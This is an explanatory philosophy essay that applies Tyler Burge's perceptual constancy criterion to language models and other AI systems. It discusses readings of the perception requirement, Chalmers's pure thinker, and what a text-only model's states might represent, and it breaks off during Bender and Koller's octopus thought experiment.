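# Objective representation without perception: applying the constancy criterion to AI systems

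## The constancy criterion and the terms needed to apply it

The constancy criterion is a claim about when a sensory state represents the world rather than merely reacting to it. The American philosopher Tyler Burge proposed it in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a book on what a mind needs to refer to things outside itself, and returned to perception in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2021). Burge had humans and other animals in mind, but the criterion also bears on AI systems, including text-only language models, models that also take images, agents that use software tools, and robots with cameras. Applying it to them requires terms from both the philosophy of perception and machine learning.

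### What the criterion says

Only some mental states can be right or wrong about something. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, imagine a man hunting scorpions in the Arizona desert. Under a small rock he sees what looks like a scorpion, but it is plastic, so his visual experience is inaccurate. He then sits on a real scorpion and feels pain, which can't be accurate or inaccurate. Unlike the pain, the visual experience has accuracy conditions (Burge calls them "veridicality conditions"), meaning that the world has to be a certain way for the experience to be correct. Here, an *objective representation* is an internal state that presents something in the world as being a certain way, independently of the system's own stimulation, and so can be accurate or inaccurate.

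The *proximal stimulus* is what reaches a system's input surface, such as light on a retina or tokens in a prompt. The *distal cause* is the thing or property in the world that produces the stimulus. *Underdetermination* means that many different distal causes could have produced the same proximal stimulus. For example, a trapezoid of light on the retina might come from a square table at a slant or from a trapezoidal table seen face on, and the light alone does not determine which.

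Burge distinguishes perception from *sensory registration*, in which a state varies reliably with the stimulation but represents nothing beyond it. In perception, the state continues to represent the distal cause as the stimulation changes. This requires a *perceptual constancy*, which is a capacity to represent an object or property "as the same, despite radically different proximal stimulations" (Burge, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*). Burge states the criterion on page 413 of *Origins of Objectivity*: "perceptual constancies are necessary as well as sufficient for perceptual objectification and perceptual representation". By "objectification", Burge means forming a state that is about something beyond the perceiver's own surfaces and peculiarities.

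That sentence is about *perceptual* representation. So is a second formulation on the same page, which makes constancies the mark of "a perceptual system" (quoted in Coliva 2012, *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge*). It is therefore an open question whether the criterion applies to a system with no senses, and the criterion has three competing readings.

Burge is also less sure that constancies are necessary for objectification than the page 413 wording suggests. A few pages earlier, he writes that a perceptual system achieves objectification by exercising constancies, "and I am inclined to believe only by" exercising them, a hedge that Schwarz quotes in *Review of Tyler Burge*. The necessity claim is the one that would disqualify an AI system for lacking constancies.

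Burge places even human smell and taste below the threshold. According to Coliva's summary, he does so because the chemical blends reaching the nose are too amorphous to support a constancy, and because taste deals with mixtures already in the mouth. Both senses are useful and respond regularly to chemicals, so usefulness and regularity are not enough to meet his threshold. Schwarz thinks Burge has merely stipulated this result, and asks whether our sense of temperature doesn't sometimes misrepresent how hot a thing is.

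### Two surfaces, one signal

A small calculation shows what a constancy has to achieve. Take a pale surface that reflects 0.8 of the light falling on it, under 100 units of light, and a dark surface that reflects 0.2, under 400 units. The signal that reaches the eye is the product of the two numbers:

0.8 × 100 = 80

0.2 × 400 = 80

The eye receives 80 units in both cases. It would also receive 80 units from a surface of reflectance 0.5 under 160 units of light, one of reflectance 0.4 under 200, or infinitely many other combinations.

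If the light on the pale surface rises to 400 units, the signal rises from 80 to 320. A light meter correctly shows 320, which is sensory registration. A system with lightness constancy still reports 0.8, the surface's reflectance, even though its input has quadrupled.

No fixed conversion from signal to reflectance can do this. A device that always assumed 100 units of light would give 0.8 for both the pale surface and the dark one, and 3.2 for the pale surface in strong light, which is impossible because no surface reflects more light than it receives. The system needs information from more than one patch of the scene, and it needs a bias towards some explanations of the signal over others. Burge calls the processes that supply this bias *formation principles*. They are law-like and, in a passage Adams and Maher quote, "serve to privilege certain among the possible environmental causes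 over others". They work because the world is fairly regular. For example, few tables change shape as someone walks round them, so a visual system can ignore that possibility.

*Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, by Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, describes a good example from lightness research. Under the anchoring rule in a theory by the psychologist Alan Gilchrist and colleagues, the visual system takes the highest luminance in view to be white. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that white means a reflectance of 1 and that a white card lies beside each surface. The system then divides the signal from each surface by the signal from the card beside it.

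| Scene | Signal from surface | Highest signal in view | Light meter | Anchoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale surface (0.8), light 100, white card | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Dark surface (0.2), light 400, white card | 80 | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Pale surface (0.8), light 400, white card | 320 | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |
| Dark surface (0.2), light 400, no card | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the card has been removed. The dark surface is now the brightest thing in view, so the rule classifies it as white, which is badly wrong. The system is working as it always does, but its usual assumption fails in this setting. Burge explains misrepresentation in general the same way. A constancy mechanism operating in abnormal conditions represents the normal cause when the actual cause is something else.

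Ganson and colleagues stress that a rule of this kind has to account for a system's failures as well as its successes. Correct answers across many scenes are decent evidence of a constancy. The evidence is much better if the system also shows the particular illusions that a proposed rule predicts, because a lookup table or a lucky shortcut would tend to fail in other cases.

For Burge, formation principles describe the transformations that a perceptual system carries out, much as the law of gravity describes how a stone falls. The system does not consult these principles, and he rejects the idea that the perceiver applies them even in "implicit" reasoning. An assessor therefore does not need to find the principles written down in a system.

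### What counts as a constancy

Stability is easy to achieve, and some of it is irrelevant to constancy. A surface's apparent shade stays the same when someone cuts the surface into a different shape, but Ganson and colleagues point out that psychologists do not call this lightness constancy. Lightness constancy is stability through changes in the amount of light reflected to the eye. That amount depends on both illumination and reflectance, so a system with lightness constancy must have some way to separate the two. Burge uses "constancy" more broadly. He counts it as "distance constancy" when a red circle, a blue square and a moving black body can all look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues argue that this is not a constancy as psychologists understand the term.

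The dispute matters more for machines than for animals, because engineers can easily build a network whose output ignores some feature of its input. On the generous usage, almost any such insensitivity might count as a constancy. The stricter usage seems safer for AI. It requires that the system could mistake the change in the input for a change in the property in question.

Experiments on frogs are an example of such a test. Early researchers found cells in the frog's retina, nicknamed "bug detectors", that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots, which suggested that frogs react to spots on the retina. Later experimenters separated the size of the spot from the size of the object. As Adams and Maher relate, frogs usually showed no feeding response to small spots that came from large, distant objects, but did respond to large spots that came from small objects close by. Their behaviour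 followed the real size of the object, the distal cause, rather than the size of the spot on the retina, the proximal stimulus.

A system can meet the constancy criterion without fully recovering the distal value. Adams and Maher describe under-constancy, in which a healthy perceptual system normally settles on a compromise between the proximal and distal values. If people meet the criterion despite this, a system would not fail it just for reporting 0.85 for the pale surface when the light went up.

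### Why correlation and usefulness fall short

Two older theories would make the assessor's job far easier. According to the first, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Burge objects that this leaves no room for error. A state that can never be wrong has no accuracy conditions. Adams and Maher illustrate the objection with the fossil of a dinosaur's thighbone, whose size and shape carry information about the bone that produced it. Someone may misread the fossil, but the fossil itself cannot misrepresent the bone, because it indicates only what actually caused its size and shape.

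The second theory adds biological function. A heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. In the same way, a sensory state might have the function of indicating predators and malfunction when it occurs with no predator there. This allows for a kind of error, but Burge replies that it is the wrong kind. A fast, inaccurate alarm may serve an animal better than a slow, accurate one, and then the state does its biological job while getting the world wrong. In an interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez's *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". Both theories still have sophisticated defenders despite these objections. Philosophers also disagree about whether constancy itself is enough for representation.

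Burge keeps function as a necessary condition. On Adams and Maher's account of him, every genuine perceptual representation also has a biologically evolved function of indicating something in the environment. Read strictly, this would exclude every artefact, whatever its constancies. The sentence on page 413 does not include this condition. To apply the constancy criterion to machines, an assessor has to allow that design or training can supply a function where evolution did not. This concession is not far-fetched. Ganson and colleagues note that the approach to vision Burge builds on began in machine vision, where engineers wanted accurate descriptions of the surroundings so that a robot could function properly.

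### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a number called a *weight*. The model receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then revises each vector using information from the others, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". The network's *internal activity* consists of these vectors and the other values it computes while processing an input. In ordinary use, the activity changes with every token while the weights stay fixed.

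If a language model has states that represent anything about the case at hand, the natural place to look for them is its activity. If Burge's formation principles correspond to anything in the model, it would be to regularities in how the weights turn input into activity.

The weights come from training. In *next-token training* the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next, given the ones before:

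P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a base model for use. Developers first train it on examples of prompts with suitable responses, then use human rankings of its responses to favour those that people judge more helpful, honest and harmless. A *text-only model* is a language model that is trained only on text and takes only text as input.

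Neither kind of training, as described, compares a sentence with what it is about. Next-token training favours what somebody wrote, and the rankings favour what somebody preferred. Both favour accuracy to the extent that the writers and raters were accurate or cared about accuracy. It doesn't follow that the model only predicts tokens or only pleases people. Millière and Buckner call the first of these inferences the redescription fallacy, because it treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. Finding out whether a network has developed states that track the world, because such states help with prediction, requires examining the trained network.

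One of the two main tools researchers have for this is the *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a feature from a model's internal activity. For example, a competent speaker continues the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher might record the model's activity on thousands of such fragments, train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and then test it on new fragments. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it.

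An *intervention* addresses that gap. The researcher changes the internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity. The model then became worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been relying on that information.

These tools correspond fairly closely to the two theories that Burge rejects. A successful probe establishes a correlation, which the fossil also has. A successful intervention establishes that a state helps produce the output, which is closer to usefulness. Both results are worth having, but neither is yet evidence of a constancy. To get that evidence, the experimenter has to test the system as the frogs were tested, by varying the input widely while the relevant fact stays the same, varying the fact while the input barely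 changes, and seeing which of the two the internal state follows.

### The questions in order

An assessor should answer the questions below in order, because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant. For example, if the criterion only distinguishes perceiving from sensing, a text-only model's lack of perceptual constancies is not evidence that it lacks objective representation.

1. Which version of the threshold is in force? It might only separate perception from mere sensing, it might require all representation to trace back to a perceiver somewhere, or it might require the system itself to perceive.
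2. What is the proximal stimulus for this system, and which distal cause could lie behind it?
3. Do experiments reveal an internal state that follows the distal cause through large changes in the input, and does the system use that state?
4. If the system does not perceive, could its states have content from another source, such as the people who wrote its training text, its own inferences, or a formal subject matter like mathematics?
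5. Which of these answers change when the system also has an image encoder (a network that turns an image into vectors), access to tools and documents, or a robot body?
6. In the light of all this, is it right to say that the system believes something about the world?

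## Deciding whether a system that represents must itself perceive

The constancy criterion, as Burge words it, covers only sensory states. If a text-only model has no sensory states, it meets the criterion trivially, and this doesn't settle whether the model represents anything. To conclude from the criterion that the model represents nothing, we need a further premise connecting all representation to perception.

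Burge can't accept the simplest such premise, that every representation, sensory or not, exercises a perceptual constancy. In the interview by Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, he counts beliefs, intentions, desires and hopes as representational states, along with perceptions. The belief that dolphins are mammals is accurate, but it doesn't keep track of a dolphin through changes in light or distance. Coliva likewise reports that, for Burge, representation occurs in thought and language as well as in perception. The missing premise therefore has to be that representations other than perceptions must depend on perception in some way for their content.

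### The premise each reading adds

The three readings of the criterion differ in how much dependence they require.

| Reading | Premise added to the criterion | Result for a text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | Undecided. Evidence for or against representation has to come from elsewhere. |
| Lineage | All representation traces back to perception somewhere, possibly in other minds. | Not excluded, because perceivers wrote the training text. Whether that connection gives the model content is a further question. |
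| Individual | A system can represent only if that system itself perceives. | Excluded, unless its handling of text counts as perception. |

The lineage reading gives only a necessary condition. Perceivers build photocopiers, and every page a photocopier produces has a causal history that goes back to someone's perception, but nobody concludes that the photocopier represents what the page is about.

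The individual reading leaves open, among other things, when the system must perceive. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) distinguishes the view that a thinker must have had the capacity to sense at some time from the view that it must have that capacity, or at least imagery, now. A person who lost every sense in an accident but went on thinking would meet the first requirement, and would also meet the second if they still had imagery.

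The individual reading also leaves open what the system must perceive. A historian can think about Aristotle without ever having perceived him, so the requirement can't be that a thinker perceives each thing it thinks about. If a thinker only has to perceive something or other, then a text-only model that couldn't think about Aristotle would meet the requirement as soon as somebody connected it to a working visual system facing a wall. A defender of the individual reading has to explain what perception contributes to thoughts about things the thinker has never perceived.

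### What Burge's texts support

Burge gives perception priority. In *Perception: Where Mind Begins* (2014), he asks which beings first had minds "in evolutionary order" and calls perception the most primitive type of representational state. *Perception: First Form of Mind* has the same theme and distinguishes the capacities for perceiving from those for thinking.

These are claims about what came first and what is simplest. They don't imply that each thinker's representations depend on that thinker's own perception. Vertebrates had gills before lungs, but a dog breathes without gills. Similarly, if perception was the first kind of representation on Earth, a later kind might depend on it in every individual, in some, or in none, and we can't tell which from the evolutionary record.

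Burge does make claims about dependence in his work on *anti-individualism*, the view that most mental states are what they are partly because of relations between the individual and a wider environment. Burge and Muñoz-Suárez set out several such relations. Some are causal relations to physical things, either in the individual's own learning history or in the evolution of the capacities it inherits. Others depend on people "whom we rely on for connection to the environment", and these underlie some of our understanding of concepts, especially those we express in language. For beliefs in logic and mathematics, the dominant relation is successful representation of the subject matter, which Burge lists separately from the causal relations.

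This is close to the lineage reading for thought about the physical world, but it doesn't support that reading for mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the perceptual side some support by describing thoughts about arthritis, water and sofas as parasitic on basic perceptual categories, in ways that nobody fully understands. But it also lists communication with others and theorizing among the ways someone can acquire the concept of water.

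A general principle on page 68 of *Origins of Objectivity* is looser still. As worded in *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011), it requires an individual's representational state to be associated with some accurate representational states that actually refer to a suitably related subject matter. Roughly, nobody can be wrong about everything. A child with false beliefs about unicorns, for example, needs some accurate ones about things like horses and horns. The principle's examples of representational states are belief and perception, but it doesn't require the accurate states to be perceptions.

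The best support for the individual reading comes from Burge's papers on *de re* thought, which is thought that picks out its object through some direct, demonstrative-like connection. "That red sphere", said of a ball in view, expresses such a thought. "The shortest spy in the world" does not, since it picks out whoever fits the description and the thinker need have no other connection to that person. Thought of this purely conceptual kind is *de dicto*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, Burge argued in 1977 that any individual with *de dicto* beliefs must also have *de re* beliefs. One could build an argument on that:

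1. Any system with beliefs has some *de re* beliefs.
2. *De re* beliefs require the believer to perceive what they are about.
3. So any system with beliefs perceives.

Burge rejects line 2. He allows *de re* representation outside the empirical domain, such as in thoughts about numbers. He also allows it where a person relies on others for the perceptual connection, although his later definition of *de re* attitudes includes the word "autonomously" to set those cases aside.

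A defender might answer that people who rely on others' words still have to perceive those words by hearing or reading them. Burge once held that a person could be warranted in believing something on another's word without any support from perception, but he later called this a large mistake, because the hearer must first perceive the words. A text-only model does differ from people in this way, since it receives tokens without seeing or hearing anything. But Burge's correction is about what justifies a belief. A belief needs content before anyone can ask whether it is justified, and he didn't retract the claim that content can depend on communication.

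On balance, Burge's texts support the narrow reading of the criterion itself and something like the lineage reading for concepts of the physical world. They don't establish the individual reading. Some uncertainty remains because the last chapter of *Origins of Objectivity* points towards an account of the origins of propositional thought, in which Burge would presumably state what thought requires from perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had not yet published that account.

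Language models don't automatically qualify on the narrow reading either. Schwarz complains that Burge makes every representational state other than perception highly intellectual, since beliefs have to be propositional and go with general abilities for abstract logical reasoning. If so, a system that doesn't perceive would have to think in order to qualify, because a modest, half-perceptual kind of representation wouldn't be enough.

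### The case for a perceptual base

The idea that thought needs the senses is much older than Burge. Chalmers quotes Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image; Aquinas, who held that nothing reaches the intellect except through the senses; and Hume, who held that all simple ideas come from impressions. But he points out that Aristotle and Aquinas were writing about humans. Both allowed that God or angels could think without senses. So their authority doesn't support a requirement for every possible thinker, which a verdict on AI would need.

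The modern version is the *symbol grounding problem*, which is the problem of how the symbols inside an AI system come to mean anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed it in 1990, using the example of a person who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each unknown word leads only to more unknown words, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Something outside the dictionary has to connect at least some of the words to things, and Harnad thought that sensory and motor capacities must do this.

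The example is persuasive about dictionaries, but it doesn't show that only perception could break the circle. It also conflates two tasks that Chalmers (2023) separates in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the slides for the lecture behind his paper: explaining what makes a text mean what it does, and using text as fallible evidence of meaning. Text alone can't determine its own meaning, since the same marks could have meant something else. Using text as evidence is more feasible. Chalmers notes that language models can learn to translate well between two human languages from large amounts of text in each, without paired translations. A learner with only two monolingual dictionaries might have been expected to fail at that. Still, matching Chinese words to English ones isn't the same as connecting either to the world, so the translation result doesn't answer Harnad's question about the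 source of meaning.

Other authors apply the idea directly to language models. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, whom Chalmers quotes, hold that word meaning must rest on perception and action in both people and AI systems. If they mean the system's own perception, they are applying the individual reading to words. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models have no body and no lasting world to be aware of, so their common sense is only "skin deep". Taken at face value, this is a weaker objection, because a system with shallow knowledge of lemons would still know something about them and so represent something.

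### Chalmers's reply: a thinker without senses

Chalmers condenses the case against language models into a short argument:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

He thinks premise 1 may be false. If any channel for outside input counts as a sense, then text input is one, and models that process images or control a body have more. If a sense requires rich experience or a picture-like format, text-only models arguably have none. Pointing to text input does little to show that a system perceives in Burge's sense, because an input channel on its own provides only sensory registration, which falls short of perception.

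Chalmers replies to premise 2, which he states as the claim that, necessarily, any being that thinks at a time was able to sense then or earlier. One possible counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and he offers the *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and doesn't even have imagery.

The philosopher Avicenna proposed an early version of this idea in the eleventh century. He described a man whom God creates fully formed and floating in space, with his sight veiled and his limbs spread so that they don't touch, and held that the man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has unused eyes and skin, and perhaps bodily feelings and imagery too, so he only approximates a thinker without senses. Chalmers knows of no real human case. Helen Keller, who lost sight and hearing in childhood, kept touch, taste and smell. He thinks it very likely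 that a human born with no senses would never come to think, and he rests his argument on possible non-human thinkers.

He argues that we can conceive of an AI system without senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Since what we can conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference, such a pure thinker is possible unless there is a defeater, and he finds none that convinces him.

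One candidate is that thinking has a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that all human thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses, and conclude that thinking is that state, as chemists concluded that water is H₂O. An AI system without senses would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so centred on human beings, and adds that even if it were, a system that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks.

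The other candidates are theories about what thought consists of, and he answers each in the same way. Sensory experience may partly constitute some concepts, such as *red*. Relations to the environment may partly constitute some thoughts, as Burge's own arguments suggest, and so may tools, the body and movement. These moderate claims are plausible, but premise 2 requires the much stronger claim that *all* thought depends on one of these things. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argues that human concepts, including mathematical ones, have a sensory basis, accepts that AI systems might have concepts without one.

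Chalmers concedes that these quick arguments are far from conclusive. Their weak point seems to be the description of the conceived case. We can easily imagine a machine whose internal symbols interact as thoughts about numbers would, but it is harder to be sure that the symbols we have imagined *mean* numbers. Harnad meant his dictionary example to raise that doubt. Chalmers doesn't offer a full theory of content in the paper, though he favours a view on which abstract concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's own psychology. His disagreement with Harnad is therefore about whether such a role can be enough. On arithmetic, Burge is closer to Chalmers than to Harnad, because he doesn't treat causal contact with the environment as the main source of mathematical content.

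If pure thinkers are possible, the individual reading is false as a universal claim, because a pure thinker can't sense and so can't perceive. The lineage reading is harder to refute this way, because a pure thinker built by engineers would have perceivers in its history. Refuting it would take a pure thinker with no perceivers in its history, such as an angel or a being that came into existence by chance.

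### What a pure thinker could think about

Chalmers allows the pure thinker not only arithmetic but also logical concepts such as *and*, concepts of itself and of thinking, and general concepts such as *object*, *property*, *cause*, *law* and *truth*. With these it could form hypotheses about a world outside itself: that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, that there are quantities related by certain laws. If it can introspect, it might test such hypotheses to a limited extent by looking for the best explanation of patterns in its own thinking. He calls it a "structuralist" thinker because it grasps how the world might be organized but not what any of it is like.

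However, a purely structural hypothesis can place almost no constraint on the physical world, as the mathematician Max Newman argued against Bertrand Russell in 1928. For example, a hypothesis might claim only that there are three quantities, one of which is the product of the other two. The numbers 6, 2 and 3 make it true, whatever the physical world is like. The hypothesis constrains the world only if its relations are causal or lawful. So the pure thinker's representations of physical reality depend on it having a concept of causation, and an empiricist like Hume would deny that it could get one without experience.

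Some limits Chalmers concedes outright:

- It could not fully possess sensory concepts such as *red*, *painful* or *loud*. At best it would grasp red as a scientist would who knew all the physics of colour but had never seen any.
- It would lack a full grasp of bodily actions such as dancing, and of space as we experience it, though it could have a mathematical conception of space.
- It could not think of a thing as *that*, in the way someone does who is looking at it.
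- It arguably could not have the concept of Barack Obama, or of water, because those concepts require a connection to the man or to the stuff.

The last two limits matter most for objective representation, because much of what people say to a language model is about particular people, places and materials.

Burge's paper *Other Bodies* (1982) gives a reason to think Chalmers is right to concede them. It starts from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Adam on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth know no chemistry and have matching experiences and habits, yet Adam thinks about water and his counterpart thinks about the other liquid, which Burge calls "twater". Burge then imagines Adam in a world that contains neither water nor other speakers. Nothing in Adam's repertoire would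 now make his word mean *water* rather than *twater*, or any number of other things. Burge concludes that Adam would not have the concept of water.

A pure thinker with no one to talk to is in the same position as this solitary Adam, or a worse one. If it describes a lake on Earth in wholly general terms, the description could equally fit an exact duplicate elsewhere, and then it picks out neither. Chalmers suggests a better description, *the entity causing this thought*, which singles out one thing if the thought has a single cause. But this requires introspection, because a thinker that couldn't attend to its own thoughts couldn't pick out *this thought*. The resulting reference is also thin. The thinker could wonder whether the cause is a lake or a demon only if it had those concepts from somewhere.

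*Other Bodies* contains an exception that helps the pure thinker. In a note, Burge says he is inclined to think that a sufficiently precise thinker could introduce a concept of a natural kind without any causal contact with it, as seems to happen when chemists anticipate a substance before anyone discovers it. So he doesn't make contact with a kind an absolute condition for thinking about it. The exception helps with kinds more than with individuals, though, and it may not extend to a being without senses, since the chemists who predict a new element have already handled many others.

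A pure thinker with the concept of a cause could therefore have accurate or inaccurate thoughts about the physical world in general. Its thoughts about particular physical things would be few and indirect.

A text-only model is much better placed, because it isn't cut off from other speakers. Chalmers describes a *pure thinker/talker*, a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. After receiving sentences about Obama's presidency and birthplace, it could start to think about Obama, much like people who know of him only from newspapers. It would still not fully grasp *red*, and it could use *that person* only by following someone else's use of the phrase. Burge's solitary Adam fits this picture well, since he had neither water nor a community that talks about it, and either would probably have been enough. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are thinker/talkers, but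 he concludes that a lack of senses beyond language doesn't prove they aren't.

### Choosing a reading and keeping to it

The narrow reading is the most plausible version of Burge's criterion because it matches his wording and leaves room for beliefs that exercise no constancy. But it gives an assessor almost no basis for judging a system that has no senses. The lineage reading has more content and agrees with what Burge says about concepts such as *water*, but it fits mathematics badly.

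The individual reading is right about one class of thoughts. A system cannot think of a cup as *that cup*, in the way people do when they see it, without perceiving the cup. But neither Burge nor the grounding theorists whom Chalmers discusses seem to have given an argument for extending the requirement to all representation, and the pure thinker is a serious obstacle to finding one.

The easiest mistake is to change readings halfway through an argument. Consider this one:

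1. Smell doesn't represent anything, because it has no constancies.
2. A text-only model has no constancies either.
3. So a text-only model doesn't represent anything.

Line 1 applies the criterion to a sense, as the narrow reading permits. Line 3 follows only if nothing can represent without constancies, which is a much stronger claim. By the same reasoning, the belief that seven is prime would represent nothing, since it has no constancies.

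On the lineage reading, a system's states must trace back to perception in order to represent, but that alone is not sufficient. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model's states represent what the writers of its training text perceived just because those states trace back to the writers' perception. By the same argument, the photocopier would represent what the writer of a copied page perceived.

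People also apply different readings of the criterion to different cases. An assessor may accept a historian's thoughts about Aristotle because other people's testimony connects those thoughts to him, but reject a model's states about Aristotle because the model has never perceived anything. The difference may be justified, but the assessor has to explain what being able to see contributes to the historian's thoughts about Aristotle, since neither the historian nor the model has seen him.

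## Identifying the proximal stimulus and the distal cause for a text-only model

For a text-only model, the proximal stimulus is the sequence of tokens in the prompt. The distal cause is harder to identify, because the tokens have several causes and the model's state might represent any of them or none.

Suppose a woman in Paris looks out of her window and sees that the Seine has risen over its quays. She concludes that the river has flooded and types "The Seine has flooded the quays" into a chatbot. Software splits her sentence into tokens, and the model turns them into internal activity, though any step in this chain can fail.

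| Link | In the example | How the next link could differ anyway |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Water covers the quays | She looks the other way and sees no water |
| Perception | She sees the water | She takes it for a film set and doesn't believe there is a flood |
| Belief | She believes the river has flooded | She lies and types that the quays are dry |
| Text | Her sentence | The same words in capitals produce different tokens |
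| Tokens | The model's input | Earlier text in the conversation changes the activity |
| Activity | The vectors inside the model | |

### From the tokens back to the river

The flood affects the model only through the tokens. If a prankster types the same sentence to the same model after the same text, the model's activity is the same, even though there is no flood. This doesn't show that the activity represents only tokens. A table affects a person's visual system only through light, and a good hologram could send the same light to the eye, yet vision represents tables. We need some other reason to choose one link in the causal chain as what the activity represents.

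Some of the model's states may be about the text itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for measuring the cognitive abilities of AI systems, treats "text perception" as a separate modality that works through tokens, and lists trouble with spelling among its flaws. A system with this ability might recognise "flooded", "FLOODED" and "floooded" as the same word although the tokens differ. This looks a little like a constancy, but only the word stays constant, and recognising a word is not the same as representing what it refers to.

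Other states may be about the author's mind. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose value predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind. That may be right, but the neuron could instead be following the tone of the text. A paid reviewer who hates a product can still write a glowing review, and people who label reviews by reading them will call it positive. A neuron that followed only tone could therefore match their labels perfectly.

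The same problem affects the general definition that Li and colleagues propose. Let *w* be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into text, *f* the part of the network that turns the text into activity, and *g* a simple probe. The network contains a model of some aspect of the world, φ, if

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*(α(*w*)))

In words, reading the activity with the probe gives the same answer as looking at the world directly. In the flood example, α includes everything the woman does (seeing, believing and typing). If she and every other author were always accurate and sincere, the flood, the sight of it and the belief in it would all give the same value, and we could not use a probe to tell which of them the activity was about. We could do so only with cases in which these values differ, such as when an author is mistaken or insincere.

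Most people judge violet to be fairly similar to red, although the two lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses models' answers to questions about sensory qualities to estimate how much information about perception can be extracted from language. If a model's internal states place violet near red, they match human colour vision more closely than they match wavelength. Those states might still be about colours as people see them.

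For animals, Burge has a reason to favour the distal cause. In Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, he explains that the first candidates for what a perception represents are the physical things that matter to activities like eating, mating and navigating. This tends to rule out proximal stimulation, because animals eat flies, not patterns on the retina. What the animal can discriminate using its constancies then narrows the candidates. But a text-only model doesn't eat or navigate, and it directly handles only text. The same rule would therefore favour text over rivers, unless training gives some of the model's states a function that concerns the world.

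### What training supplies and what the prompt supplies

Two causal chains connect the Seine to the model's activity. In the training chain, generations of people saw the river and wrote about it, and an algorithm adjusted the model's weights to fit what they wrote. In the prompt chain, the woman sees this morning's flood and types a sentence.

Training connects a text-only model to the world through a long but real causal chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that text "bears the world's imprint" because the people who write it live in the world, so training on text gives a model indirect links to the things people write about. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, from books and testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model differs substantially from a person because it depends entirely on such sources.

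*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) expresses the training chain in terms of probability. It treats each sentence *m* in a corpus as a sample from a distribution that depends on what the members of a society have sensed (*x*) and done (*a*):

*m* ~ *q*(*m* | *x*, *a*)

Training gives the model an approximation to *p*(*m*), the overall probability of each sentence, without the *x* and *a* that produced any particular one. The model learns that people often write about the Seine flooding, but not what the author of a given sentence was looking at.

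The two chains can support different conclusions. Burge holds that accurate perception requires "that it be caused by what it is a perception of" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Origins of Objectivity*). The training chain ended before this morning's flood began, so it can't put the model in perceptual contact with the flood, just as a childhood beside the Seine doesn't let someone in Toronto see the river today. Any perception of the flood would have to come through the prompt. The training chain could still help determine which *kinds* of thing the model's states are about, such as rivers or floods, since Burge gives an individual's learning history that sort of role.

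Many prompts contain nothing to perceive. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) found that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" makes its internal states more like those of networks trained on images or sound. The model proceeds as if it had visual or auditory evidence, although the prompt contains none. The effect must come from what the model learned in training about how people describe sights and sounds.

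### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that a text-only system can't connect words to the world is a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which usually concerns something outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form, such as marks on a page, can't learn this relation, because it gets only one side of it.

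Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

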